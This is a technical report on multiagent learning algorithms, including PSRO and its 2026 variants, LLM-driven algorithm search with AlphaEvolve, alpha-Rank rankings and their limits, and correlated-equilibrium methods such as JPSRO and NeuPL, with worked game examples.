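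Lanctot and colleagues then compared both forms of PSRO with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. PSRO's NashConv fell faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. PSRO won more against fixed opponents, which included a random player and a policy computed by CFR. The researchers explain this by saying that PSRO mixes only once, when it picks a policy at the start of a game, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average policy for each situation and so can get the probabilities right late in a hand. PSRO's policies, however, were trained to beat many specific opponents, including weak ones.

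PSRO is therefore a reasonable choice when opponents are likely to make mistakes, but a weaker one for finding an accurate equilibrium in poker. It later did poorly in the large comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, but Bighashdel and colleagues credit methods inspired by PSRO with some of the best results in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego.

### What the loop costs

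With $n$ players and $K$ policies each, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four players each go from nine policies to ten, adding $10^4 - 9^4 = 3{,}439$ combinations. If each combination needs 1,000 games for a reliable average, the program has to play about 3.4 million games to update the table, whereas training one new policy may take about 10,000. With two players, the same step adds only 19 combinations, or 19,000 games. The table is therefore mainly a problem in games with several players, which is also where deep cognitive hierarchies help most. Their memory use grows in proportion to $n^2K^2$, which is no improvement on the full table for two players but is much less for six.

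Training also takes a lot of computation, because every round needs a full reinforcement learning run for each player. Earlier remedies included Pipeline PSRO, which trains several policies in parallel, and NeuPL, which stores the whole set in one neural network so that new policies can reuse what old ones learned. Researchers published further variants in 2026, mostly for two-player zero-sum games.

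Liu and colleagues fill the table with results from the games a new policy already plays against the existing ones as it trains, instead of running separate games. These results are somewhat out of date because the policy keeps improving, but they are good enough to identify a weak policy. The program keeps a fixed number of policies (30 worked well) and drops one whenever it adds another.

To choose which policy to drop, the program finds an equilibrium of the rough table and sets aside every policy the equilibrium uses. It repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left, then drops the policy with the least weight in the last group. It doesn't simply drop the policy with the lowest average score, because a policy that loses to several weak opponents may be the only one that beats the strongest.

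Standard PSRO took 1.8 times as long as this method on two-player Goofspiel, 2.6 times as long on Leduc poker and 6.2 times as long on three-player Goofspiel. The new method also reached lower exploitability in both two-player games, although its lead over the best alternative in Leduc poker was slight. The final meta-strategy is harder to calculate, because PSRO normally uses the payoff table for this and the new method has only a rough one.

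In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) reduced the number of training games by collecting one set in which all players follow their current meta-strategies, then training every player's new policy on it. With two players, this halves the number of games. The method worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc poker, because players who follow their current policies rarely try the moves that a better policy would use.

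The best remedy was for each player to sometimes use the new policy it was still training. When players did this half the time, the method was nearly as accurate as standard PSRO. Going back to separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap but required about a tenth more games.

Bighashdel and colleagues also prove an error bound. If players deviate from their meta-strategies with probability $\delta$ while collecting data, and each new policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to that behaviour, then no player can gain more than $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ by deviating from the final result, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. At $\delta = 0.5$, the setting that worked best, the bound is at least $R$, which is the most any player could gain anyway. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at this setting, and only the experiments support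 using it.

### Choosing which policy to add

Reducing the computation per round helps less if the algorithm adds the wrong policies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with any meta-solver that uses only the payoff table. For each such meta-solver, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The table contains no information about strategies the program has not yet found, so one can always design a game in which those strategies make the meta-solver's choices useless. In many of these games, PSRO would finish within a few rounds if its meta-solver had access to the full payoffs.

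Their alternative, Global PSRO, evaluates a set of policies by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the set can reach against opponents from the whole game. In rock-paper-scissors this is 1 for Rock alone, 1/3 for Rock and Paper, and 0 for all three, so it shows progress that is not visible from the equilibrium of the small game. An earlier variant, Anytime PSRO, trained new policies against the least exploitable mixture. Global PSRO also compares several possible additions before choosing one.

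In each round, the program takes one mixture from an ordinary meta-solver and several random mixtures, and trains a response to each. A single network produces all the responses, with the mixture as part of its input. The program then estimates how exploitable the set would be with each response added, by training an opponent against the expanded set while adjusting the set's mixture. It keeps the response that makes the set least exploitable and the opponent trained to test it.

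These extra steps require more practice games, so Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same total budget. On 13-card Goofspiel, after about 154 million steps, Global PSRO had an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with an equilibrium meta-solver, 0.191 for Anytime PSRO, and 0.132 for the best version of NeuPL. When the program chose at random among the same candidates, results on smaller games became much worse, which suggests that the selection step matters. On Kuhn poker, the equilibrium meta-solver did as well or slightly better. The table soon covers almost all of a game that small, so there is little left to learn from outside it.

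Some versions of double oracle adjust the strategies' weights a little after every round of play, using the multiplicative weights rule from the first section of this report, instead of solving each small game from scratch. They go back to equal weights whenever they add a strategy, which discards everything learned about the older ones. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, November 2026) presents a variant that instead gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start.

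This is easy to calculate because a strategy's total payoff over $\tau$ past rounds equals $\tau$ times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture, so the program only has to store that average. Suppose two old strategies have weights of 2 and 1, and the newcomer would have earned 3. The new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first old strategy is still twice as likely as the second. A reset would make all three equally likely.

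With $k$ strategies and $T$ rounds, exploitability shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{k/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$ for the version that resets. The improved rate applies to exploitability measured only against opponents' strategies that the program has already found, and it rests on the assumption that new strategies do not receive nearly all of the weight too often. In experiments on matrix games, poker and Goofspiel, Wang and colleagues got better results when they reduced the influence of the past record than when they used it in full.

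### Using a language model to search for algorithms

People developed all these variants by trying out ideas by hand. A team at Google DeepMind automated part of this work with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team applied it to CFR and PSRO.

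The search began with existing code. In each step, AlphaEvolve picked a program, favouring those with good scores, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to change the code to reduce exploitability. For CFR, the model could rewrite how the program accumulates regret, turns regret into a policy, and averages the policies. For PSRO, it could rewrite the meta-solver used in training and the one used to evaluate the result. AlphaEvolve then scored the new program by exploitability after 1,000 rounds of CFR, or 100 rounds of PSRO, on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice.

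The researchers tested the winners on these four games and 14 that the search had not used. VAD-CFR, the new version of CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 when compared with seven versions designed by people. SHOR-PSRO, the new version of PSRO, ranked first on 12 and no lower than third on the rest.

Both programs were complicated, so Li and colleagues removed parts to see which ones mattered. Three parts of VAD-CFR turned out to be essential:

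- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average policy. Early policies are poor, and in ordinary CFR they stay in the average. The delay takes up half of the 1,000 rounds on which the search scored each program.
- It forgets negative regret quickly. From one round to the next it keeps nearly all of an action's positive regret but only a third to a half of its negative regret, so an action that once did badly soon gets another chance.
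- It counts the latest regret a second time, as a forecast of the next round, and raises the totals to the power of 1.5 before turning them into probabilities. This favours the actions with the most regret.

WOP-CFR, a simplified program with only these three parts, was about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on the 14 new games but about six times as exploitable on the four training games. The researchers compared the programs by averaging the logarithm of their exploitability over the middle half of the games, which limits the effect of outliers. The search had evidently fitted some of the code to the training games. The extras it added had also become dependent on each other. Removing either of the two main ones alone made results on the new games worse, and results improved only when all the extras were removed together.

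PM-PSRO, the simplified version of PSRO, was about 13% less exploitable than SHOR-PSRO on the new games. It applies regret matching to the payoff table, but compares each policy's payoff with the unweighted average payoff of all the policies in the set instead of the current mixture's payoff. It also runs the meta-solver for more steps as the set grows, and uses the same meta-solver for training and evaluation.

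These results come from a single run of the search, and another run might have found different mechanisms. People also had to decide which parts of the generated code to keep. Many of the 14 new games were larger versions of the training games, such as Kuhn poker with four players instead of three. All had fewer than 350,000 information states, and the PSRO experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs. In a large game, PSRO needs policies trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet tested PM-PSRO with them. Nor has anyone proved that either simplified algorithm converges.

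## How does alpha-Rank rank agents that beat one another in cycles?

PSRO produces a set of trained policies and a table of their results against each other. Any project that saves several versions of a program can make a similar table. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it is not obvious which policy is best. Alpha-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues published in July 2019, scores each policy by how long it would last in a simulated evolutionary contest.

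### Why not use Elo or a Nash equilibrium?

Researchers usually rank game-playing agents with Elo, a rating system devised for chess. Each agent has a single number, and the difference between two agents' numbers predicts the result of a match. Equal ratings predict an even match, and an agent with a 400-point lead has predicted odds of ten to one in its favor.

Suppose three agents play like rock, paper and scissors. Each always beats one of the others and loses to the other, so Elo gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. No set of ratings could predict all three results, because Rock would need a higher rating than Scissors, Scissors than Paper, and Paper than Rock. Omidshafiei and colleagues also note that adding copies of a weak agent to the pool inflates the Elo ratings of the agents that beat it.

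A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table can handle cycles, and others had already used one for ranking. Omidshafiei and colleagues objected that equilibria are intractable to compute in general-sum games, that a game may have several, and that agents that learn may circle forever without reaching one. The first two objections matter little in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium is easy to compute and the most evenly spread one can always be chosen. The case for alpha-Rank in those games depends on the third objection and on a difference in purpose. An equilibrium prescribes how often to use each policy against a rational opponent, whereas alpha-Rank describes which policies would persist if players kept replacing worse policies with better ones.

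### From mutants to a ranking

Alpha-Rank starts with a population of $m$ individuals who all play the same policy. One of them, the mutant, switches to a different policy at random. The model then repeatedly picks two individuals and lets the first copy the second with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (f_2 - f_1)}},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their payoffs. The parameter $\alpha$, called the ranking intensity, controls how much payoffs matter. At zero, copying is a coin flip. When $\alpha$ is large, individuals almost always copy a better policy and almost never copy a worse one.

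Mutations are so rare that each mutant's policy either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. The number of mutants meanwhile rises and falls by one at a time. If the new policy earns $\Delta$ more than the old one, a fall is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ times as likely as a rise, however many mutants there are. It follows that a single mutant takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

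or $1/m$ if the two policies earn the same. This is the fixation probability. With 50 individuals and $\alpha = 0.1$, a mutant that earns 2 more takes over 18% of the time, an equally good one 2% of the time, and one that earns 2 less about once in 100,000 attempts.

In a game with several players, each player has a separate population. A profile lists the policy that each population currently plays, and $\Delta$ is the payoff one player would gain by switching policies while the others keep theirs. Symmetric two-player games need only one population, and $\Delta$ is then the mutant's payoff against the old policy minus the old policy's payoff against the mutant.

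The takeovers form a Markov chain over the profiles, meaning that the probability of each move depends only on the current profile. From each profile, the chain picks one of the possible single-player switches with equal probability and makes it with probability $\rho$. Otherwise it stays at the current profile. Every $\rho$ is above zero, so the chain can get from any profile to any other, and over a long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each. These shares, called the stationary distribution, are the alpha-Rank scores. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small $\alpha$ and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

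### Markov-Conley chains

At high $\alpha$, one can almost read the ranking off a diagram called the response graph. It has a dot for each profile, and an arrow from one profile to another if a single player could make that switch and earn at least as much. A random walk along the arrows eventually enters a group of profiles that no arrow leaves, in which every profile can be reached from every other. A Markov-Conley chain is a random walk within such a group. It is named partly after the mathematician Charles Conley, who proved that any dynamical system splits into parts that keep recurring and parts that it passes through and leaves.

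If the group contains only one profile, no player can gain by switching, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies. A group can also be a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every stable region where the replicator dynamics can end up contains at least one Markov-Conley chain. The chains are therefore a crude but computable substitute for the full dynamics.

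As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, alpha-Rank's own chain becomes a walk along these arrows. But a game may have several closed groups, and a walk that enters one can never reach another. To keep the groups connected, users either choose a large but finite $\alpha$ or allow a small probability of moving against an arrow. Either method guarantees a unique set of scores, but outcomes can still tie for the top score. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the movies. Going to the opera together and going to the movies together each score 0.5.

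### An uneven game of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose Rock beats Scissors by 2, while the other two wins are worth 1. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | +1 | 0 |

At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose Rock 1/4 of the time, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/4. Against this mixture, Rock earns −1/2 + 2/4 = 0 on average, and Paper and Scissors also earn 0, so neither player gains by switching. Paper is the most common choice because if it were played less, Rock, which earns 2 for beating Scissors, would become profitable.

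With a population of 50, alpha-Rank gives these scores:

| $\alpha$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a Rock mutant has a 33% chance of taking over a Scissors population, while the other two winning mutants each have an 18% chance. Scissors populations are therefore replaced sooner, and Scissors scores lower. At $\alpha = 10$, all three takeovers are practically certain, so winning by 2 is no better than winning by 1. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that each policy also scored 1/3 at high $\alpha$ in a more lopsided version of the game, even though its equilibrium is 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16.

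High-$\alpha$ rankings depend only on who beats whom. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) gives the rule for two-player symmetric games. A mutant takes over with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if it beats the old policy, $\varepsilon$ if it loses and 1/2 if they tie, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. This makes the ranking independent of the units in which payoffs are measured, but an agent that wins 51% of its games against a rival gets the same credit as one that wins 99%. The scores also don't tell a player how often to use each policy. In the uneven game, a player who matched the scores by choosing each policy a third of the time would lose an average of 1/3 per game to an opponent who always chose Rock.

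If a fourth policy joins and loses to each of the others by 1, its mutants almost never take over, and any other mutant can easily displace it. It scores about 0.00002 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and practically zero at higher values. The other three policies still score 1/3 each at high $\alpha$, so adding a hopeless agent doesn't affect how alpha-Rank scores the rest.

Adding a copy of an existing strategy, however, can change the ranking. If we add a second Rock instead, two kinds of mutant can displace a Scissors population, so it lasts half as long. At high $\alpha$, Paper's score rises to 0.4, and Scissors and the two Rocks get 0.2 each. Paper ranks first even though the second Rock adds no new way of playing. Elo has the same flaw, whereas a Nash equilibrium would split Rock's share between the copies.

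The response graph can at least reveal duplicate policies. In *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) drew the graph for rock-paper-scissors with a second Rock. Grouping policies with similar connections merged the two Rocks and recovered the original game. They aimed to compare games rather than correct rankings. Versions of Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, were close together on their map of games even though their payoff tables ranged from 20 × 20 to 1000 × 1000. They also found that the double oracle algorithm tends to take longer to solve games with more cycles in their response graphs.

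### What happened with trained agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried alpha-Rank on tables of results from five kinds of agent:

| Agents | What they ranked | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Go) | 7 versions with different components | full version 1.0 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 56 snapshots from one training run | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14, 0.05 |
| Simulated soccer, two against two | 10 agents | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 |
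| Kuhn poker, three players | 64 profiles | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12 |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 256 profiles | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Leduc poker | 9 profiles of PSRO policies | one profile 1.0 |

Unsurprisingly, the version of AlphaGo that combined all three components (a policy network, a value network and simulated playouts) beat the others, and there were no cycles. An earlier method based on plots of the replicator dynamics had reached a similar conclusion, but each plot could show only three agents, so someone had to inspect 35 of them.

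In chess, alpha-Rank placed the last AlphaZero snapshot first, but later snapshots did not always rank higher. A snapshot from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of snapshots from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. The most evenly spread Nash equilibrium also put its weight on late snapshots, though its weights did not match alpha-Rank's ranking for some of them.

The soccer agents had many cycles, which makes them the best test of what alpha-Rank adds. Alpha-Rank's top three were the agents that the original soccer study had identified as strongest. Cycles kept the scores of three more agents positive, although the original study had not included them in its top group. Elo cannot represent these cycles.

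The poker tables rank profiles instead of single agents. In Kuhn poker, each player could use a random policy or a policy from one of three rounds of fictitious play. The profile in which every player used the latest policy ranked second in the three-player game and fifth in the four-player game. In Leduc poker, the profile of policies from the first of three PSRO rounds received the entire score, so neither player would have gained by switching to a later policy.

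These rankings are plausible, but there is no known correct ranking to compare them with. The experiments mainly show that alpha-Rank can summarise tables that people would struggle to interpret.

### Noisy results

All of this assumes an exact payoff table, but in practice the entries are averages over a limited number of games. Since high-$\alpha$ rankings depend only on who beats whom, a small error can have a large effect. Suppose a lucky streak in the uneven game makes Paper appear to beat Scissors narrowly. Paper then seems to beat both rivals, and its score jumps from 1/3 to 1.

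Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games are enough to avoid this. At infinite $\alpha$, the whole ranking is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of games for each profile is more than

$$\frac{8 M^2}{\Delta^2} \ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible payoff, $\Delta$ is now the smallest gap between any two payoffs that have to be compared, $|S|$ is the number of profiles and $K$ is the number of players. With two players, ten policies each, payoffs between −1 and 1, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, the formula gives about 7,200 games per profile. Reducing the gap to 0.01 raises this to about 720,000. For finite $\alpha$, where the sizes of the payoffs also matter, their bound grows exponentially with $\alpha$.

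Nobody knows the smallest gap in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also designed ResponseGraphUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each payoff. It keeps sampling a pair of profiles until their intervals no longer overlap, then moves on to the undecided pairs. If two payoffs are equal, it may never stop. Rowland and colleagues also show how to turn uncertainty about payoffs into a range for each agent's score. They search the response graphs consistent with the data for the ones that give the highest and lowest scores.

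Rashid and colleagues object that this means playing games for comparisons that can't affect the ranking. If two agents lose to everybody else, for instance, it doesn't matter which is better. Their alternative keeps a probability distribution over possible payoff tables and picks the match that should reduce uncertainty about the ranking the most. It performed competitively with ResponseGraphUCB on simple test games, but choosing a single match in a game with four policies per player took 80,000 alpha-Rank calculations. That makes sense only when matches are slow or need a lot of computation. A match in the video game Dota 2, for example, can take two hours.

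### The dispute over scaling

Like PSRO's payoff table, the list of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with four policies each have more than a million profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues call alpha-Rank tractable because its running time is polynomial (at most cubic) in the number of profiles.

Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) reject this claim in *αᵅ-Rank*. They argue that the real input is the list of each player's policies, so the running time is exponential in the size of the input. They say the reasoning behind the claim would also make the travelling salesman problem easy, if every possible route were treated as part of the input. According to the paper, alpha-Rank's creators replied that the input is the payoff table.

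Both sides are right by their own definitions. Theorists normally measure algorithms for games like these against the size of the payoff table, as they do in the hardness results for Nash equilibria, so the comparison with Nash is fair. But someone still has to fill in the table, which is impossible with many players. Yang and colleagues also conjecture that finding the top profile from the list of policies is NP-hard, but they don't prove it. They argue that the obvious way to check an answer takes exponential time, which isn't enough to establish NP-hardness.

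Their cost estimates are less convincing. They estimate that building the Markov chain for about 20 players with eight policies each would cost a trillion dollars, but their own operation count and hourly rate give roughly $72,000. Storage would be the bigger obstacle, since the list of scores alone would have about $10^{18}$ entries. They also price the payoffs for a set of Go agents at $207 million, but that figure is based on the computation used to train the agents, which their owners had already paid for.

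Yang and colleagues then built a solver that estimates the stationary distribution by sampling one profile at a time, so it never stores the whole chain. On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it was about 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel's alpha-Rank and used half the memory. They added a double oracle step that computes best responses to the current top profile instead of to an equilibrium. With these methods they ranked games of up to about 33 million profiles on one machine. In a driving simulation with five cars and 3,125 profiles, the solver correctly ranked the profile of five sensible drivers first. The worst case is still exponential. A poor choice of starting policies can also make the double oracle version miss the best profile, so they ran it several times from different starts.

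### Games that unfold over time

Alpha-Rank needs only a payoff table, so it can rank policies for long games as easily as single moves. The poker and soccer tables were examples of this. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) turned the idea into a procedure for dynamic games, in which each action changes the situation the players face next. The user chooses a set of playing styles, trains a policy for each, simulates every pairing and runs alpha-Rank on the average payoffs.

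They tested it on a cooperative puzzle in which two agents colour the blocks of a grid so that neighbouring blocks differ. The 11 agent styles were based on preferences for warm or cool colours, for blocks with few or many neighbours, and for using few or many colours. They simulated each pairing 5,000 times. The top profile paired an agent that preferred warm colours and blocks with few neighbours with one that preferred cool colours and blocks with many neighbours. It scored 0.42 at $\alpha = 2$ and 1 at high $\alpha$. This pairing makes sense because the two agents' preferences rarely lead them to the same block or colour.

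In Koliou and Vouros's payoff table, the top profile is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can earn more by changing style. They name two other profiles as the only equilibria, but in each of those, one agent would gain by switching. The table therefore contradicts their claim that alpha-Rank and Nash equilibrium disagree here.

The table also shows how easily the winner can change. The same two styles with the seats swapped did not make the top six. Yet the rules seem to treat both seats alike, and the warm-colour agent's average payoff differed by only 0.02 between them (3.17 and 3.15), which is probably simulation noise. On two other grids, different pairs of styles came first.

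## What changes when there are more than two players or interests partly coincide?

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium a player learns, because every equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game. So players can train separately, find different equilibria and still play correctly against each other.

This stops working once interests partly coincide, as in the stag hunt. Another example is two drivers who meet on a narrow road:

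| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Keep right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers choosing which side of the road to use have three equilibria. Both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal odds and average 0. If one driver learned in Britain and the other in France, each follows an equilibrium policy, but both get −1, which is worse than in any of the three equilibria. More training wouldn't help, because neither policy contains a mistake. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* that the guarantees hold only when everybody plays the same equilibrium.

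A third player introduces the same problem even if the payoffs add up to zero. If the driving game gains a third player who has no moves, pays out whatever the drivers win and collects whatever they lose, the game becomes zero-sum, but the drivers still face the same choice as before.

### Correlated equilibrium in the game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve:

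| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets the lower payoff. In the third, each driver independently goes straight with probability 1/3. They crash in one game out of nine, and each receives an average payoff of 4.67.

In 1974, the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed letting a shared signal coordinate the players. A device picks a pair of actions at random from a distribution that everybody knows, then privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. If $\sigma$ is the distribution, then for every player $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

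$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le 0.$$

Suppose the device never recommends a crash and gives each of the other three outcomes a probability of 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. This driver also obeys, because swerving earns an average of 4 and going straight 3.5. Each driver averages 5, more than in the independent equilibrium. The device can raise the probability that both swerve to 1/2, which increases the average to 5.25. If that probability were any higher, a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight, because the other driver would be likely enough to swerve.

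Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that the concept doesn't require an actual device to issue recommendations. If the players have the same prior beliefs and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected payoff, the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium.

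A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. Players decide whether to follow the device before they hear its recommendation, and their only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. Formally, the sum above also runs over $a_i$. The two concepts coincide when each player has only two actions, as in Chicken, so showing the difference takes a third. Suppose drivers can also swerve late, which gives them half a point less than an ordinary swerve and makes no difference to the other driver. The device tosses a coin to decide which driver to tell to go straight, and tells the other to swerve late. Following it earns an average of 4.25, while always swerving earns 4 and always going straight earns 3.5, so both drivers would agree in advance to follow it. But a driver who has just heard "swerve late" would rather swerve at once and get 2 instead of 1.5. The distribution is therefore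 a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, and it works only if drivers stick to their agreement after hearing the recommendation.

Both kinds are much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, because the conditions are linear in $\sigma$ and a linear program can find a solution for any number of players. The practical difficulty is providing the device, which Marris and colleagues describe as a trusted outside party that gives each player a secret recommendation. Whoever designs it must know all the players' payoffs, and the players must agree on the distribution beforehand. A traffic light can act as the device at a junction, but strangers who meet once usually have nothing like it. If the two drivers in Chicken used private coins instead of a shared one to decide who goes straight, they would crash a quarter of the time, and their average payoff would fall from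 4.5 to 3.75.

### Joint PSRO

Ordinary PSRO gives each player a separate meta-strategy. In joint PSRO (JPSRO), which Marris and colleagues introduced, the meta-solver returns a single distribution over combinations of policies. A correlation device then recommends a whole policy to each player once, before the game starts.

JPSRO has two versions. To reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one new policy per round against the others' part of the distribution. To reach a correlated equilibrium, each player needs more training runs per round, one for each policy that the device might recommend, because the player learns something different from each recommendation about what the others will do.

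Marris and colleagues proved that both versions converge, using much the same argument as for double oracle. A response that gains anything must be a new policy, and a finite game eventually runs out of new policies. The proof assumes exact best responses. The process takes exponential time in the worst case, though it was much faster in practice.

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the meta-solver has to choose one. Marris and colleagues suggest the one that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by the Gini impurity $1 - \sum_a \sigma(a)^2$. This equilibrium is unique, and a standard quadratic program finds it.

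JPSRO was tested on three small OpenSpiel games. In three-player Kuhn poker, several meta-solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, two players with a common payoff must agree on a compatible trade. Meta-solvers that computed an exact coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible score there, while the usual PSRO meta-solvers did not. JPSRO also found the best total payoff in Sheriff, a game of smuggling and bribery.

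The last two results depended on how OpenSpiel's best response solver broke ties. When several actions were equally good, it always chose the first one on the list, so both players settled on the same convention without having learned it. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) reran JPSRO with a solver that spreads its choice over tied actions. It still converged to an equilibrium, but no longer to the one with the highest total payoff in Trade Comm or Sheriff. The convergence guaranteed by the theorem therefore still holds, but the earlier high payoffs were partly luck.

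### Alpha-Rank as a meta-solver

Two years before JPSRO, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, had tried to avoid the choice between equilibria by using alpha-Rank as the meta-solver. Alpha-Rank gives a single answer in any game, with any number of players. But it doesn't fit with ordinary best responses, as they showed with a zero-sum game like this one (the entries are the row player's payoffs):

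| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other strategy by a small margin, so in the full game alpha-Rank gives it the entire score. But PSRO never finds X if it starts from C. It first adds D, the best response to C. D then gets the entire score, so PSRO adds A, the best response to D. A then gets the entire score, so PSRO adds B, the best response to A. With all four in the set, alpha-Rank gives A, B, C and D weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (The paper prints slightly different weights, but the outcome is the same.) Against this mixture, C averages 38.7 because of its huge win over B, while X averages 0.1. The best response is therefore C, which is already in the set, so the algorithm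 stops.

The trouble is that alpha-Rank, at high intensity, considers only who beats whom, while a best response also depends on the margin. Muller and colleagues replaced it with a preference-based best response, which maximises the total weight of the policies it beats:

$$\max_s \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[u(s, s_j) > u(s_j, s)\big].$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the weight of policy $s_j$, and the bracket equals 1 if $s$ wins and 0 otherwise. X now scores 1, and no other policy scores more than 0.4. With several players, the rule counts the profiles in which a player would earn more by switching to the new policy.

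In symmetric two-player games, Muller and colleagues proved that this version always reaches the group of policies to which alpha-Rank gives its score, although it may find only one cycle within the group. With separate populations for each player, it can still get stuck, and it is sure to find a complete group only if every response must be a policy not yet in the set. In random games with up to five players and 30 strategies each, the new rule consistently found more of the policies that alpha-Rank ranks highly than ordinary best responses did.

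Reinforcement learning normally maximises average payoff, so it can't always compute the new response. The two objectives agree in some games, such as symmetric two-player win-or-lose games, but not in poker. Muller and colleagues therefore kept ordinary best responses in two-player poker and changed only the meta-solver. Alpha-Rank reduced NashConv about as fast as an exact Nash solver. In three-player Leduc poker, where an exact Nash solver is impractical, it reduced NashConv faster than the other meta-solvers they tried. These results support alpha-Rank as a practical way to choose training opponents, but they aren't evidence for the theory behind the new response.

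### One network for the whole population

All these methods train each new policy from scratch, so in a game with complicated movement every policy has to learn basic movement before it can learn to compete. Neural population learning (*NeuPL*; Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) stores the population in a single network. The network receives the usual observations plus a list of weights that describes the mixture of opponents. Changing the weights changes the policy, so the same network can represent both the best response to policy 1 and the best response to an equal mixture of policies 1 and 2.

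PSRO finishes training one policy before it starts the next, whereas NeuPL keeps training all of them. The meta-solver updates each policy's opponents as the estimated payoffs change. Two policies with the same opponents are identical, so the user only has to set a maximum population size. The number of distinct policies grows as the program finds new strategies worth training a response to.

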